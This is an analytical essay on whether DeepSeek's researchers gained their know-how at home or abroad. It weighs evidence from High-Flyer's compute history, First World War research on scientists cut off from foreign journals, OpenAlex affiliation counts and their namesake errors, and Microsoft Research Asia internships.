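A team needs hardware to learn by practice, and High-Flyer had it long before DeepSeek existed. Liang told Yu that the fund went from one graphics processor, the kind of chip AI labs use, to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. Its first cluster, Firefly I, had 1,100 and cost about 200 million yuan. Firefly II cost 1 billion yuan and, by Yu's account, held about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, though another figure for 2022 is 5,000. The fund rented space in a commercial data centre until it had a few hundred chips, then built its own server room.

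Each tenfold increase in cluster size brings new difficulties. In a cluster of thousands of chips, some chip or cable is nearly always failing, and the machines can spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. High-Flyer's engineers had to solve such problems for themselves, and DeepSeek borrowed some of the fund's staff when it started. This is the best evidence for the argument from practice, because the engineers began acquiring the skill years before ChatGPT made it valuable. But it is only part of the skill needed to train a language model. Keeping a cluster busy with many small jobs is easier than keeping thousands of chips working on one model for weeks, and the fund's experience would not have taught anyone how to choose a language model's training text.

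DeepSeek made it easy for its researchers to experiment. In 2024 Liang said that anyone on the team could use the training cluster at any time without approval. The company seldom assigned roles in advance, and people joined whichever projects interested them. When an idea looked promising, managers gave it more people and chips. V2's more efficient form of attention, the part of the network that relates each word to the others, began this way. A young researcher who had been summarizing how attention methods had developed thought of an alternative, and a team spent months getting it to work. He started from published research, but the months of work gave the team knowledge that no paper could have supplied.

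DeepSeek's organization stayed simple as it grew. According to LabIndex, it had a little over 100 research staff in early 2026, in three main groups for model design, computing infrastructure and data. There were only two levels, Liang and everyone else. Liang went to every group's meetings, and most weekly meetings were open to the other groups. People who work this closely can pick up each other's habits without writing them down, so one person's discovery can spread through the lab the way Collins described knowledge spreading between laboratories.

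DeepSeek set no explicit deadlines, and most people went home between six and seven in the evening. Liang believed that nobody can do good work for more than six to eight hours a day, and that tired people waste computing time on bad decisions. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites investor minutes saying that required tasks should take up no more than half of a researcher's time, leaving the rest for projects of their own choice. Nobody has tested whether any of this helped, and strong models also come from Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, where engineers work 70 to 80 hours a week according to LabIndex.

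Liang's remarks in the investor transcript also suggest that practice takes time. He says that in the later stages of training, DeepSeek mainly lacks high-quality annotated examples, and that half of its core researchers are now producing them. According to Liang, OpenAI and Anthropic started earlier, while Chinese labs had worked on this seriously for only about six months. He says more money would not speed up the work, but he expects Chinese labs to have largely dealt with the problem within a year.

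### When scientists lost the foreign journals

Liang's account comes from one company, and mostly from its founder. The First World War, which suddenly cut scientists off from foreign work, provides much more evidence on what researchers gain from it. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines what happened to these scientists' output.

The war divided the leading scientific countries into the Allies and the Central Powers, and Allied scientists then boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. Date stamps in Harvard's library show that a German journal of analytical chemistry arrived about 26 days after publication before the war, about 500 days after in 1917, and still about 100 days after in the early 1920s. The share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home.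 Citations of prewar enemy research did not fall in this way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than unwilling to credit it.

The war disrupted research everywhere, so a simple comparison of output before and after 1914 would say little about the journals. Iaria and colleagues instead compared scientists who had relied heavily on the other camp's best research with scientists who had relied on research from their own country. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations of leading research went to the enemy camp, mainly Germany. For American biologists the figure was only 6%. In simplified form, the estimate was:

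papers per year = β × (pre-war reliance on the other camp) × (1 after 1914, 0 before) + scientist's usual output + effect of the year + other controls

The coefficient β measures how much more output fell among scientists who had relied on research from the other camp than among those who had relied on research from their own country. The data covered 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930.

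American biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year after 1914 than they would have if they had fared like the biologists. Physicists in Italy, who had depended on the other camp's research more than almost anyone, published about 55% fewer than scientists who had cited only leading research from home. In fields like American biochemistry, the chance of writing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination fell by an extra amount equal to the whole pre-war chance. These estimates define leading research as the most cited 1%. When Iaria and colleagues widened the definition to the top 3%, the effect was about half as large, so the very best work seems to have mattered most.

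This is strong evidence that scientists need foreign research, but weaker evidence that reading it is enough. The war kept scientists from meeting as well as from receiving journals. There were 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and seven between 1915 and 1918. The timing also suggests that the loss of journals was only part of the cause. By the early 1920s the journal delay at Harvard was down to about 100 days, which seems too short to hold back a year's research by much. Yet the scientists who had relied on research from the other camp had not regained their earlier position by 1930. They may still have lacked personal contact, since organizers kept Germans out of about half of international conferences in 1924 and 1925, or they may never have made up for the lost years.

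DeepSeek's researchers have never lost access in this way, because they can read a new paper on the day its authors post it, but they cannot read the work that American labs keep to themselves. If the best 1% of research matters most, and the leading labs now withhold much of it, the history is a problem for the argument from publication. It is easier to reconcile with the argument from practice, since even the Italian physicists kept publishing, though much less.

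### Why so few countries have such labs

Anyone can read the papers, yet nearly all the labs close to the frontier are American or Chinese. If publications were enough, many other countries with good universities should have similar labs.

Cost is part of the explanation. According to a Chinese business magazine that Yu cites, people in the industry in 2023 commonly considered 10,000 A100s the minimum for training a large model from scratch, and at most five Chinese companies had more than that. But chips cannot be the whole explanation, because wealthy companies and governments elsewhere could also have bought them, and Meta fell behind despite having plenty.

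Defenders of local effort have a better answer in an idea from the study of business. In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognize valuable outside knowledge, take it in and put it to use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about the subject. Research therefore does two jobs, since it produces new results and also teaches the firm to understand other people's. The relationship can be put simply:

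usable knowledge = what the firm finds out itself + γ × what others have published

Here γ is the fraction of published knowledge that the firm can use. It rises as the firm does more research of its own, so two labs can get very different amounts from the same paper. For example, DeepSeek's advice to confine one type of reward to the last 400 steps of training is useful only to a team that already has such a training run working.

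Cohen and Levinthal also thought that a firm that invests too late in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it cannot tell which new findings matter. This would help explain why so few countries have frontier labs. High-Flyer was building clusters in 2019, while most companies started thinking about language models only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

The wartime evidence partly fits this. Scientists who had been more productive than the median before 1914 saw their output fall by 5 to 15 times as many papers as the others. Iaria and colleagues take this as a sign that better scientists make more use of the best research. But some of the difference would appear even if everyone's output had fallen by the same percentage, because the more productive scientists were publishing more papers to begin with.

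Absorptive capacity answers the objection only by conceding that papers alone are not enough. If γ depends on skill that a lab already has, something else must supply that skill. Local practice could do so, but so could a returnee or a professor who trained abroad. The idea is therefore compatible with the necessity claim, whose defenders can reply that the first skilled people in any country got their skill from somewhere else. The argument also risks circularity if it infers a lab's capacity from its success. High-Flyer is less open to this problem than most cases, because its clusters and engineers were in place before anyone knew whether DeepSeek would succeed. But the theory cannot settle whether its staff and their teachers had learned from people abroad, which requires evidence about their careers.

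### The turn to experienced engineers

DeepSeek's preference for inexperienced recruits weakened in 2026. In March it hired Cui Tianyi, who had worked in Hong Kong for nearly nine years as a developer and researcher at Jane Street, an American trading firm, and then co-founded another trading firm. Chow (2026), in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*, reported that he had joined the group building DeepSeek's "harness", the software that lets a language model use tools and carry out tasks on its own. In June the company said it wanted to at least double the size of every department. Hale (2026), in *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*, reported that it was looking for product managers as well as engineers.

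On 8 September DeepSeek advertised about 150 more posts for engineers with two to ten years' experience. None was in AI research, according to *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026). Some would work on online services and the interface that customers' programs use, and others on the computing systems that run agents. Cui, by then head of the harness team, explained that everything in computing gets far more complicated as it grows. Analysts Tao interviewed saw the recruitment as part of a wider shift among Chinese AI companies from training models to selling reliable services.

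The change fits what Liang said in 2023, when he acknowledged that experienced people were right for short-term goals. Keeping a service running for paying customers is such a goal, and many companies already know how to do it. A firm trying to double in size also cannot train every newcomer slowly. In the investor transcript, Liang describes catching up in coding agents as a fairly certain target, unlike getting models to keep learning after training, which nobody yet knows how to do. Hiring veterans for the agents and leaving the research to talented beginners would be consistent with that distinction.

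Product and research work overlap, however. Some of the September recruits will work on the platform that DeepSeek's researchers use, and on data engineering. Large training runs depend on this kind of work, and long experience of what goes wrong should be most useful there. If DeepSeek now prefers to hire people with that experience, Liang has in effect accepted the speed claim for part of model building.

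None of this does much to support the claim that know-how must travel with people. An engineer can get ten years' experience at Alibaba or ByteDance without leaving China, and Cui's career was in finance, not at a lab that trained frontier models. He may well have brought American methods of building software, but DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 more than a year before he arrived. Recruiting senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to run its training would depart more seriously from Liang's account, but DeepSeek advertised no research posts in September.

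## How many of DeepSeek's researchers trained only in China

In 2024 Liang said nobody behind V2 had returned from overseas. Outsiders can test such a claim because DeepSeek's papers have long author lists and publication databases record where most scientists have worked. Zegart and Johnston ran this test in April 2025, and the Hoover Institution published their update in June 2026. Both times, slightly more than half of the authors with a known history had been only at Chinese institutions. These counts are the main evidence on whether DeepSeek had people who could have brought know-how from abroad, but the database behind them often mixes up records for people who share a name.

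### The two counts

Zegart and Johnston began with the author lists of DeepSeek's five main papers up to February 2025, which covered its first language model, V2, a programming model called Coder-V2, V3 and R1. The update added V3.2 and V4. They looked up each author in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works whose profiles list a person's papers and the institutions that appear on them, year by year. They then wrote programs that turned each profile into a career path, such as China → United States → China. An author whose profile contains only Chinese institutions counts as domestically trained.

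The method therefore tracks the affiliations listed on people's publications, not their degrees or jobs. It classifies a researcher who earned a master's degree in California but published nothing there as entirely domestic, yet it records an American affiliation for someone who spent a summer there and listed the university on one paper.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
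| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| At least one foreign institution | 90 (44.8%) | 126 (46.5%) |
| At least one American institution | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |
| No known affiliation | 22 (9.9% of all authors) | 85 (23.9% of all authors) |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the update applied a stricter rule for including authors. For the 2025 count, Zegart and Johnston included everyone listed on either of two versions of the R1 paper, which had slightly different author lists. Even under the stricter rule, the pool grew by 133 people in a year.

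The domestic share barely changed, but the share with an American affiliation rose by five percentage points. There were 70 more authors with known affiliations than in 2025, and 31 more with an American affiliation. These totals could mean that DeepSeek's newer authors had more American experience, or that OpenAlex added American institutions to the profiles of people already in the first count.

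Many of these authors are not researchers. Of the 197 people on the V3 paper, 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data, 17 worked in business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. Almost a quarter therefore had jobs in which experience training frontier models hardly mattered.

### Two conclusions from the same records

Zegart and Johnston conclude that China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States, and that American institutions train researchers who then take what they learned to China. The Hoover Institution update calls these the problems of "independence" and "retention".

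The authors' career paths support the second conclusion. In 2025, 19 of the 49 authors with American affiliations had started in China, gone abroad and returned. Another 11 had started in the United States and ended up in China, while seven had gone from China to the United States and stayed. In the 2026 data, 70.3% of all authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there. The authors with American affiliations also had the most citations, averaging 4,108 in 2026. Zegart and Johnston had already described this group as central contributors in 2025.

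Both conclusions could be true, since a country can train most of its researchers at home and still depend on a minority who learned abroad. But the first suggests that DeepSeek could have managed without people who brought know-how from abroad, while the second suggests that it had dozens of them. Deciding between these readings would require knowing what the 80 people learned in America and what they did at DeepSeek, which a list of affiliations doesn't show.

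Of the 49 authors in the 2025 count, 31 had an American affiliation for only one year. Zegart and Johnston considered a year long enough to expose a researcher to leading research environments. But one year in a publication database can mean a single paper. That paper may come from a real visit, or OpenAlex may have attributed it to the wrong person.

### Careers that belong to someone else

Chinese names make such mistakes likely. The 100 most common family names cover about 87% of China's population, according to *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026). International journals also print Chinese names in pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters, which hides differences between the characters. "Wang Wei" can stand for at least three names written with different characters. When She and colleagues converted the names on 65,241 Chinese physics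 papers into pinyin, the number of distinct names fell from 81,177 to 68,601. Many people shared a name even in characters. Using a matching program, the researchers estimated that the 81,177 names belonged to 106,411 people.

According to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation*, its software assigns papers to people by comparing names, co-authors, institutions, research topics and citations. It also uses ORCID numbers, which researchers can register to identify themselves, but many papers lack them. The software can mistakenly split one person's papers among several profiles or merge several people into one profile. A merged profile, or namesake error, can attribute another person's years in America to a researcher who never left China.

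The 2025 study appears to contain several such errors. For example, Zegart and Johnston place DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in a group whose careers went back and forth between China and the United States. That does not fit his known career, which went from Zhejiang University to the fund High-Flyer. Yu singled out High-Flyer because its founder had not worked for a foreign fund.

OpenAlex lists Zhenda Xie, who is on every DeepSeek paper, as having spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Optica, an American society for optics. A physicist of the same name, now a professor at Nanjing University, did research on quantum optics at UCLA. Minghua Zhang's profile shows more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where an atmospheric scientist of that name has been a professor for many years. OpenAlex has very likely confused the DeepSeek researchers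 with these professors, since two established professors in other fields are unlikely to have also helped build language models in Hangzhou.

Xie and Zhang are two of the three people Zegart and Johnston name as examples of long stays in America. The third appears only as "B. Zhang", with ties to the University of Southern California from 2007 to 2022. An initial and one of China's most common surnames are a very weak basis for a match. All nine authors with American stays of five years or more had unusually strong publication records. Their median h-index was 25, so at least half of them had written 25 or more papers with 25 or more citations each. An h-index of 25 is normal for a professor but surprising at a company where most of the research staff were under 30.

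Some of the career paths are hard to believe even without a biography to check them against. According to the study, Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang moved to the United States and stayed, but both names appear on all five DeepSeek papers. Dejian Yang's profile includes the British branch of Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies, and Jiashi Li's includes Hoshi University, a pharmacy school in Tokyo. At least 11 of the 65 American institutions on the study's list are hospitals, medical organizations or drug companies, among them Pfizer, Amgen and a cancer centre in Texas. One author supposedly worked at Boston Children's Hospital in 2025. DeepSeek may have hired a few people with medical training to label data, but confusion with namesakes is a better explanation for the pattern.

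OpenAlex can also find the right person and give them the wrong employer. Its software matches more than 150 million different ways of writing an address to about 130,000 institutions. In *When affiliation errors become a research security problem*, OpenAlex estimates that more than 98% of its matches are correct for most universities. The matches are less accurate for companies and small institutes, especially those with short or ordinary names. OpenAlex credited a firm called Optical Sciences with papers from the Optical Sciences Center at the University of Arizona. It published these warnings in July 2026 because funders were using its data to look for researchers' links to foreign military organizations. It advised them never to treat a match as proof and to read the original address.

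The list of DeepSeek authors' American institutions includes some likely errors. Two entries are ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. The software may have recorded a number or a licence notice as an employer. Northeastern University in Boston has the same English name as a university in Shenyang, and OpenAlex could easily credit Capital University in Ohio with papers from Capital Normal University in Beijing. The profile of Daya Guo, a leading author of R1, lists Microsoft's research laboratory in Britain, although he did part of his doctoral research at the company's laboratory in Beijing. If OpenAlex confused the two, it recorded his time at an American company's laboratory in China as time abroad.

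### How often OpenAlex gets Chinese authors wrong

The most direct measurement comes from Shi, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Research on the Applicability of Author Identifiers in Scientific Paper Databases*. They compared five databases with carefully collected publication lists for 825 Chinese scientists. For each database they calculated precision, the share of papers in a profile that the scientist really wrote, and recall, the share of the scientist's papers that the profile contained. A common score, F1, combines the two:

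F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

OpenAlex's average precision was 39.7%, meaning that about six in ten of the papers it attributed to a scientist were someone else's. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 51.2%, the lowest of the five databases, compared with 85.2% for the commercial database Scopus. OpenAlex overstated the scientists' output by nearly 200%.

Shi and colleagues then repeated an earlier comparison of young scientists who returned to China with similar ones who stayed abroad. In the carefully collected lists, returnees published significantly more after moving, but the difference was not statistically significant in OpenAlex's data. Confusing researchers who share a name can therefore hide a real difference, which is a serious problem for studies that use OpenAlex to assess what returnees contribute.

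The 39.7% figure does not apply directly to DeepSeek. The 825 scientists came from all the natural sciences, received their doctorates between 1997 and 2014, and had published an average of 56 papers. Two thirds of the doctorates were American. DeepSeek's authors are younger, so many have fewer papers for OpenAlex to sort. Shi and colleagues also found the OpenAlex profiles by searching for full names, which probably returned more profiles of other people than starting from a paper the scientist was known to have written. Zegart and Johnston do not explain how they chose between profiles with the same name, and they do not describe checking them against researchers' CVs.

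Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested OpenAlex on a more recent sample of 900 Chinese scholars. It had more than one profile for 87 of them and none for 72. Under the name Zhiguo Zhang, they found three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three people. They describe OpenAlex's precision as "not high". But its recall was above 90% in information science and electronics, the field closest to DeepSeek's, so it seldom missed those researchers' papers.

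*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found OpenAlex much more reliable. It checked 100 authors from two leading machine learning conferences by hand, and 96 had entirely correct lists of papers. These authors had published at the conferences between 2003 and 2012, when far fewer Chinese researchers took part, so the result is weaker evidence of OpenAlex's reliability for an author list made up almost entirely of Chinese names.

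*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also argues that the damage is limited. It describes an OpenAlex profile for "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, but notes that only 0.31% of the 111,329 AI authors in its sample had an h-index above 100. This check catches only profiles that combine a great many papers. Merging the profiles of two junior researchers would produce an ordinary h-index, but could still add an American university to the record of someone who had never been there.

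The errors continued into the period of the second count. In May 2026, Augustyn (2026) complained on OpenAlex's user forum, in *Significant errors in author information*, that a profile for Miaosen Pang, who studies metal alloys, also contained biomedical papers. Augustyn's team had found several such cases after checking only a few papers. In January, OpenAlex (2026) had promised to completely rewrite its author matching by the end of March, but it said in its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) that the work was unfinished.

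DeepSeek's publication figures look as though they include merged author profiles. Authors in the 2025 count averaged 61 publications each, and half of the core researchers had at least 51. Zegart and Johnston took this as evidence that the staff were more experienced than the press had suggested. These figures are hard to reconcile with LabIndex's description of a young staff, mostly without doctorates. Such researchers do not usually have dozens of publications, but their totals would rise quickly if their profiles included papers by other people with the same names.

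A comparison with OpenAI also suggests that some DeepSeek authors' profiles merge the records of several people. OpenAI's o1 authors averaged about as many publications, 59, but roughly 75 citations per publication, against about 17 for DeepSeek's authors. Harzing (2026), in *The myth of the academic superstar*, found a more extreme version of this pattern in a different list of highly cited scientists, which groups people by surname and initials. Entries with Chinese names had more than seven times as many papers as the others, but fewer citations per paper, because one or two prominent scientists shared an entry with many obscure ones. Merged profiles may not explain the whole gap between OpenAI and DeepSeek, since OpenAI's staff did write some of the most cited papers in AI.

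Merged profiles may even account for the finding that DeepSeek's authors with American experience are the most accomplished. When OpenAlex adds another person's work to a profile, it adds that person's papers, citations and institutions. In 2025 the authors with American affiliations had an average of 101 publications, against 61 for the whole group. American training might have made them more productive, but the same gap could appear if none of them had ever left China, because the profiles with the most papers by other people would also be the most likely to contain an American affiliation.

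### What the errors do to the domestic share

The domestic share is uncertain partly because 85 of the 356 authors in the 2026 count have no known affiliation. The share would be 40.7% (145 authors) if all 85 had been abroad and 64.6% (230 authors) if none had. More than half of the authors with records had never held an affiliation outside China, but this may not be true of all DeepSeek's authors. In 2025, when only 22 authors had no known affiliation, the range was 49.8% to 59.6%.

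The true figure is probably in the upper part of the range. In 2025 ten of the missing authors had profiles with no institution, and they averaged 4.4 publications. Zegart and Johnston thought they were probably junior staff. Junior researchers have had less time to work abroad, although some may have earned a first degree there, which a publication database would not show.

These limits assume that the other 271 records are correct. Namesake errors mostly lower the domestic share, because one false foreign address removes a researcher from the domestic group. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five Chinese namesakes has a foreign address on at least one paper. If OpenAlex merges a purely domestic researcher with three random namesakes, the chance that the profile still looks purely Chinese is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Adding papers from namesakes who stayed in China doesn't change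 how a researcher is classified, so these errors do not balance out.

Other errors push the share up. *The many faces of mobility* (2018), which used a different matching program, found that the program tended to split East Asian authors into several profiles, making them appear to move less than they did. If OpenAlex put a researcher's years at an American university in one profile and the DeepSeek papers in another, the American years might not be counted. The data also omit internships and visits that led to no publication, and experience at foreign companies' laboratories in China, which have Chinese addresses.

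Let *f* be the fraction of the 126 authors with foreign records who have in fact never been abroad, and *h* the fraction of the 145 domestic records that hide a foreign stay. Among authors with records, the corrected share is:

domestic share = (145 + 126*f* − 145*h*) / 271

Nobody has measured *f* or *h* for DeepSeek, so the following values are only examples. If a third of the foreign records are false and no domestic record leaves out time abroad, 42 people move into the domestic group and its share rises from 53.5% to 69.0%.

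| False foreign records (*f*) | No hidden stays abroad (*h* = 0) | A fifth of domestic records hide one (*h* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 42.8% |
| One third | 69.0% | 58.3% |
| One half | 76.8% | 66.1% |

An author with one real foreign address and several false ones still belongs in the foreign group, so *f* should be lower than the share of false addresses. If a third of the foreign records are false, it would take hidden stays in 42 of the 145 domestic records (29%) to cancel the correction. If most hidden stays are short internships, whether to count them depends on what the interns learned.

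The missing authors widen the range again. If a third of the foreign records are false and no stays abroad went unrecorded, the domestic share of all 356 authors is between 52.5% and 76.4%. Even at 76.4%, more than 80 authors have been abroad, so none of the examples supports a claim that the company had no foreign experience. Liang's claim about V2's developers could still be true, since many of the authors in the 2026 count joined later.

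### The Key Team

A percentage of all authors gives people who labelled data the same weight as those who designed the model. Zegart and Johnston therefore also looked at the 31 people who were authors on all five early papers, whom they call the Key Team. Nearly all of them worked in research and engineering. OpenAlex listed affiliations for 28 of them. Fourteen had been affiliated only with institutions in China, and eight of the other 14 had an American affiliation.

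In 2026 the Key Team again had 31 members, the people named on all seven papers. The Hoover Institution update found that only ten of them had purely Chinese careers, so the team's domestic share had apparently fallen from half to about a third.

A change in the team's members cannot explain the fall. Anyone on all seven papers must also be on the first five, so everyone on the 2026 team was also on the 2025 team. Both teams have 31 members, so they are the same people, provided that Zegart and Johnston matched the names consistently. At least four researchers whom the first study counted as purely domestic therefore lost that status in the second.

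It is unlikely that all four took posts abroad within little more than a year. Between the two studies, however, OpenAlex launched a rebuilt database with 190 million more works. The new works could have revealed real stays abroad that the first count missed, or caused OpenAlex to credit more researchers with papers by other people of the same name. Zegart and Johnston may also have corrected some matches. The update gives the team's earlier median number of citations as roughly 700, while the 2025 study put it at 501, which also suggests that the records or the way of counting changed.

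The Key Team figures are therefore too unstable to show what share of DeepSeek's core staff trained only in China. This gap matters because one core researcher who brought relevant know-how from abroad would matter more than any number of colleagues whose experience abroad was unrelated.

Four people show how much depends on a few records. The Coder-V2 paper named Daya Guo, Dejian Yang, Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao as its core contributors. All four were also core contributors to R1 and belong to the Key Team. The 2025 study recorded all four as having been abroad. It listed the Microsoft laboratory in Britain and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State for Guo, the drug research firm and a university in Sydney for Yang, Carnegie Mellon University and an institution in Singapore for Zhu, and the University of Michigan for Shao.

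If these records are right, every leader of the Coder-V2 project had foreign experience, and a majority of domestically trained researchers elsewhere in the company would be poor evidence that DeepSeek did without it. If the records are wrong, those leaders may have trained entirely in China. At least two entries, Yang's drug research and Guo's British laboratory, look like mistakes. Shi and colleagues recommend collecting complete personal profiles for samples this small instead of relying on a database's author numbers. Checking 31 careers against CVs, theses and the original papers would take far less work than another count of several hundred authors, and would show who had worked on language models abroad and when.

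## Contact with foreign know-how without leaving China

Zhenda Xie's page about his own career, *Zhenda Xie 解振达*, lists a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2018 and a doctorate from Tsinghua in 2023. Those dates are incompatible with the eight years at UCLA that OpenAlex records. Daya Guo earned both his degrees at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, so his British and American affiliations are probably mistakes too.

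A corrected count would put both Guo and Xie in the domestic group. Yet both spent most of their doctoral years as interns at a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing, Guo from 2017 to 2023 and Xie from 2018 to 2023. They worked there among an American company's researchers, so a team that never left China can still fail the test's condition on indirect contact.

### Microsoft Research Asia

The laboratory now called Microsoft Research Asia had five employees when Microsoft (1998) announced it, and planned to grow to 100. Microsoft expected to invest about $80 million over six years and to work closely with Chinese universities. The first director was Kai-Fu Lee, known for research on speech recognition. The laboratory had about 200 staff by January 2024, when the New York Times article *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (Weise, Metz and McCabe, 2024) reported that officials in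 Washington were asking whether Microsoft could keep it open. By then, many of its researchers had taken senior jobs at Chinese companies. MacroPolo (2023), a think tank that studied China's economy, gives the examples of Jingdong Wang, who became Baidu's chief scientist after 14 years at the laboratory, and Weiying Ma, who moved to ByteDance after 15.

The laboratory also trained students. Southeast University's *东南大学-微软亚洲研究院联合培养博士生项目* (2022), a brochure for applicants, describes its joint doctoral programme. Supervisors from Microsoft and the university chose students in their third undergraduate year. The students spent their fourth year at the laboratory, where they began research and wrote their undergraduate theses. They returned to the university for a year of doctoral courses, then did three or four years of research at Microsoft with a supervisor from each institution. More than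 200 students from 14 Chinese universities had joined such programmes by 2022.

Few applicants got in. Xi'an Jiaotong University (2016) offered two to four places that year and expected at most two of those students to go on to a doctorate after their year at Microsoft. Other students came as ordinary interns, for example through Microsoft Research Asia's *StarLeap Program*, which has placed students with several of the lab's research teams since January 2021.

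Even a perfectly accurate database would class graduates of the joint programme as purely domestic unless it recorded who owned the laboratory as well as where it was.

### What DeepSeek's researchers did at Microsoft

At least six DeepSeek researchers worked at Microsoft before or during their doctorates, or soon after.

| Researcher | Time with Microsoft | Subject there | Later work at DeepSeek |
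|---|---|---|---|
| Daya Guo | Intern and joint doctoral student, 2017–2023 | Models that read and write programs | DeepSeek-Coder, R1 |
| Zhenda Xie | Intern, 2018–2023 | Learning from unlabelled images | Pre-training |
| Yu Wu | Joint doctoral student, then researcher, 2019–2023 | Language and speech | Head of alignment, R1 |
| Damai Dai | Intern; paper in 2022 | Mixtures of experts | DeepSeekMoE |
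| Zhihong Shao | Intern; papers in 2023 | Mathematical reasoning | DeepSeekMath, R1 |
| Zhibin Gou | Intern; papers in 2023 | Mathematical reasoning | R1 |

Guo, Wu, Shao and Gou are four of the 18 core contributors to R1. Wu belonged to the Natural Language Computing group at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Nan Duan mentored Guo there and later wrote papers with Shao and Gou.

Guo's research subject carried over to DeepSeek most directly. At Microsoft he helped develop CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT (Tech Buzz China, *GUO Daya (郭达雅)*, 2026). CodeBERT learned from programs and ordinary text, partly by detecting words that another model had replaced with plausible alternatives. GraphCodeBERT also used information about where each variable's value came from. Guo joined DeepSeek in July 2023 and became a core contributor to its first programming model. He reportedly left for ByteDance in early 2026.

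Xie worked on images. *SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in. The method helped the team train a three-billion-parameter vision model with one-fortieth of the labelled data earlier researchers had used. Language models also learn by predicting missing pieces of their data, so some of Xie's experience was relevant to his later work on pre-training, though not to choosing the text.

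Wu had the deepest connection, because he stayed on as a full employee for more than four years after his doctorate. His best-known work there was WavLM, a speech-processing model. In September 2023 he moved to DeepSeek, where he leads the team that developed GRPO, the training method behind R1's reasoning.

Other core staff evidently did important work at DeepSeek without spending time at Microsoft. In *Deli Chen*, Chen lists two degrees from Peking University and two years at Tencent, then core contributions to every DeepSeek generation from V1 to V4. But Tencent hired people from Microsoft's laboratory, so Chen may have learned from them there.

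### Supervisors, other internships and shared papers

A student can also learn from a professor who trained abroad. Xie's doctoral supervisor, Baining Guo, earned a master's degree and a doctorate at Cornell and worked at Intel's research laboratory in Silicon Valley before joining Microsoft in Beijing in 1999. His return could therefore benefit students who were still in primary school at the time. However, he became known for his work in computer graphics, on textures, rendering and geometric models. He could teach Xie how to choose a problem or judge an experiment, but his years in America long predate modern language models.

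Junxiao Song earned his doctorate in Hong Kong, which a count of Chinese institutions may or may not treat as domestic. In *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*, his supervisor there, Palomar (2025), credits Song with proposing GRPO. *Junxiao Song*, a profile on Palomar's website, dates the doctorate to 2011–2015 and gives its subject as optimization for signal processing. GRPO modifies PPO, which OpenAI published only in 2017, so Song can't have learned the technique during his doctorate, though he may well have learned from Palomar the mathematics he later used.

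Internships at foreign companies are harder to trace because many produce no paper. Pan, a researcher on DeepSeek's models for images and text, was an intern at Nvidia from July to October 2023 and joined DeepSeek a year later. He had already taken a master's degree in Adelaide and a doctorate at Monash University, so a count of degrees would class him as foreign-trained, although people often cite him as evidence of hidden American experience. His doctoral research was about making neural networks, mostly ones that process images, more efficient to train and run. Four months is also little time to absorb a company's methods, though an intern could learn a few useful techniques in an afternoon. The Microsoft interns are better evidence of hidden contact because their degrees give no sign of it.

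Researchers can also learn from foreign co-authors without sharing an office. In 2022, Guo published a paper on program completion with Marc Brockschmidt and Miltiadis Allamanis, who worked at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England. This may be why OpenAlex gave Guo a British affiliation. If so, the affiliation misstates where he had worked but reflects a real collaboration with researchers abroad.

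Research collaborations between China and the United States are common. In November 2025 Metz and Tan, in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, reported a count of joint papers by alphaXiv, a company that tracks AI papers. American and Chinese researchers had worked together more often since 2018 than those of any other two countries. Microsoft had shared credit with Chinese organizations on at least 92 important papers, more than any other company, and Meta on at least 28. Much of Microsoft's total probably comes from its Beijing laboratory, so some of these papers may be collaborations between two teams in the same city. A shared byline can also mean anything from years of daily work to comments on a draft, so the count doesn't measure how much know-how the coauthors exchanged.

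### What the contacts could have taught

Those who cite DeepSeek against the necessity claim can reasonably reply that these contacts taught people how to do research, mostly before large language models became important, and did not pass on the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The dates alone are enough to show this for Song and Baining Guo, and the subject is enough for Xie. The argument is harder to make for Dai, Shao and Gou, because they worked at Microsoft on problems that DeepSeek would soon face.

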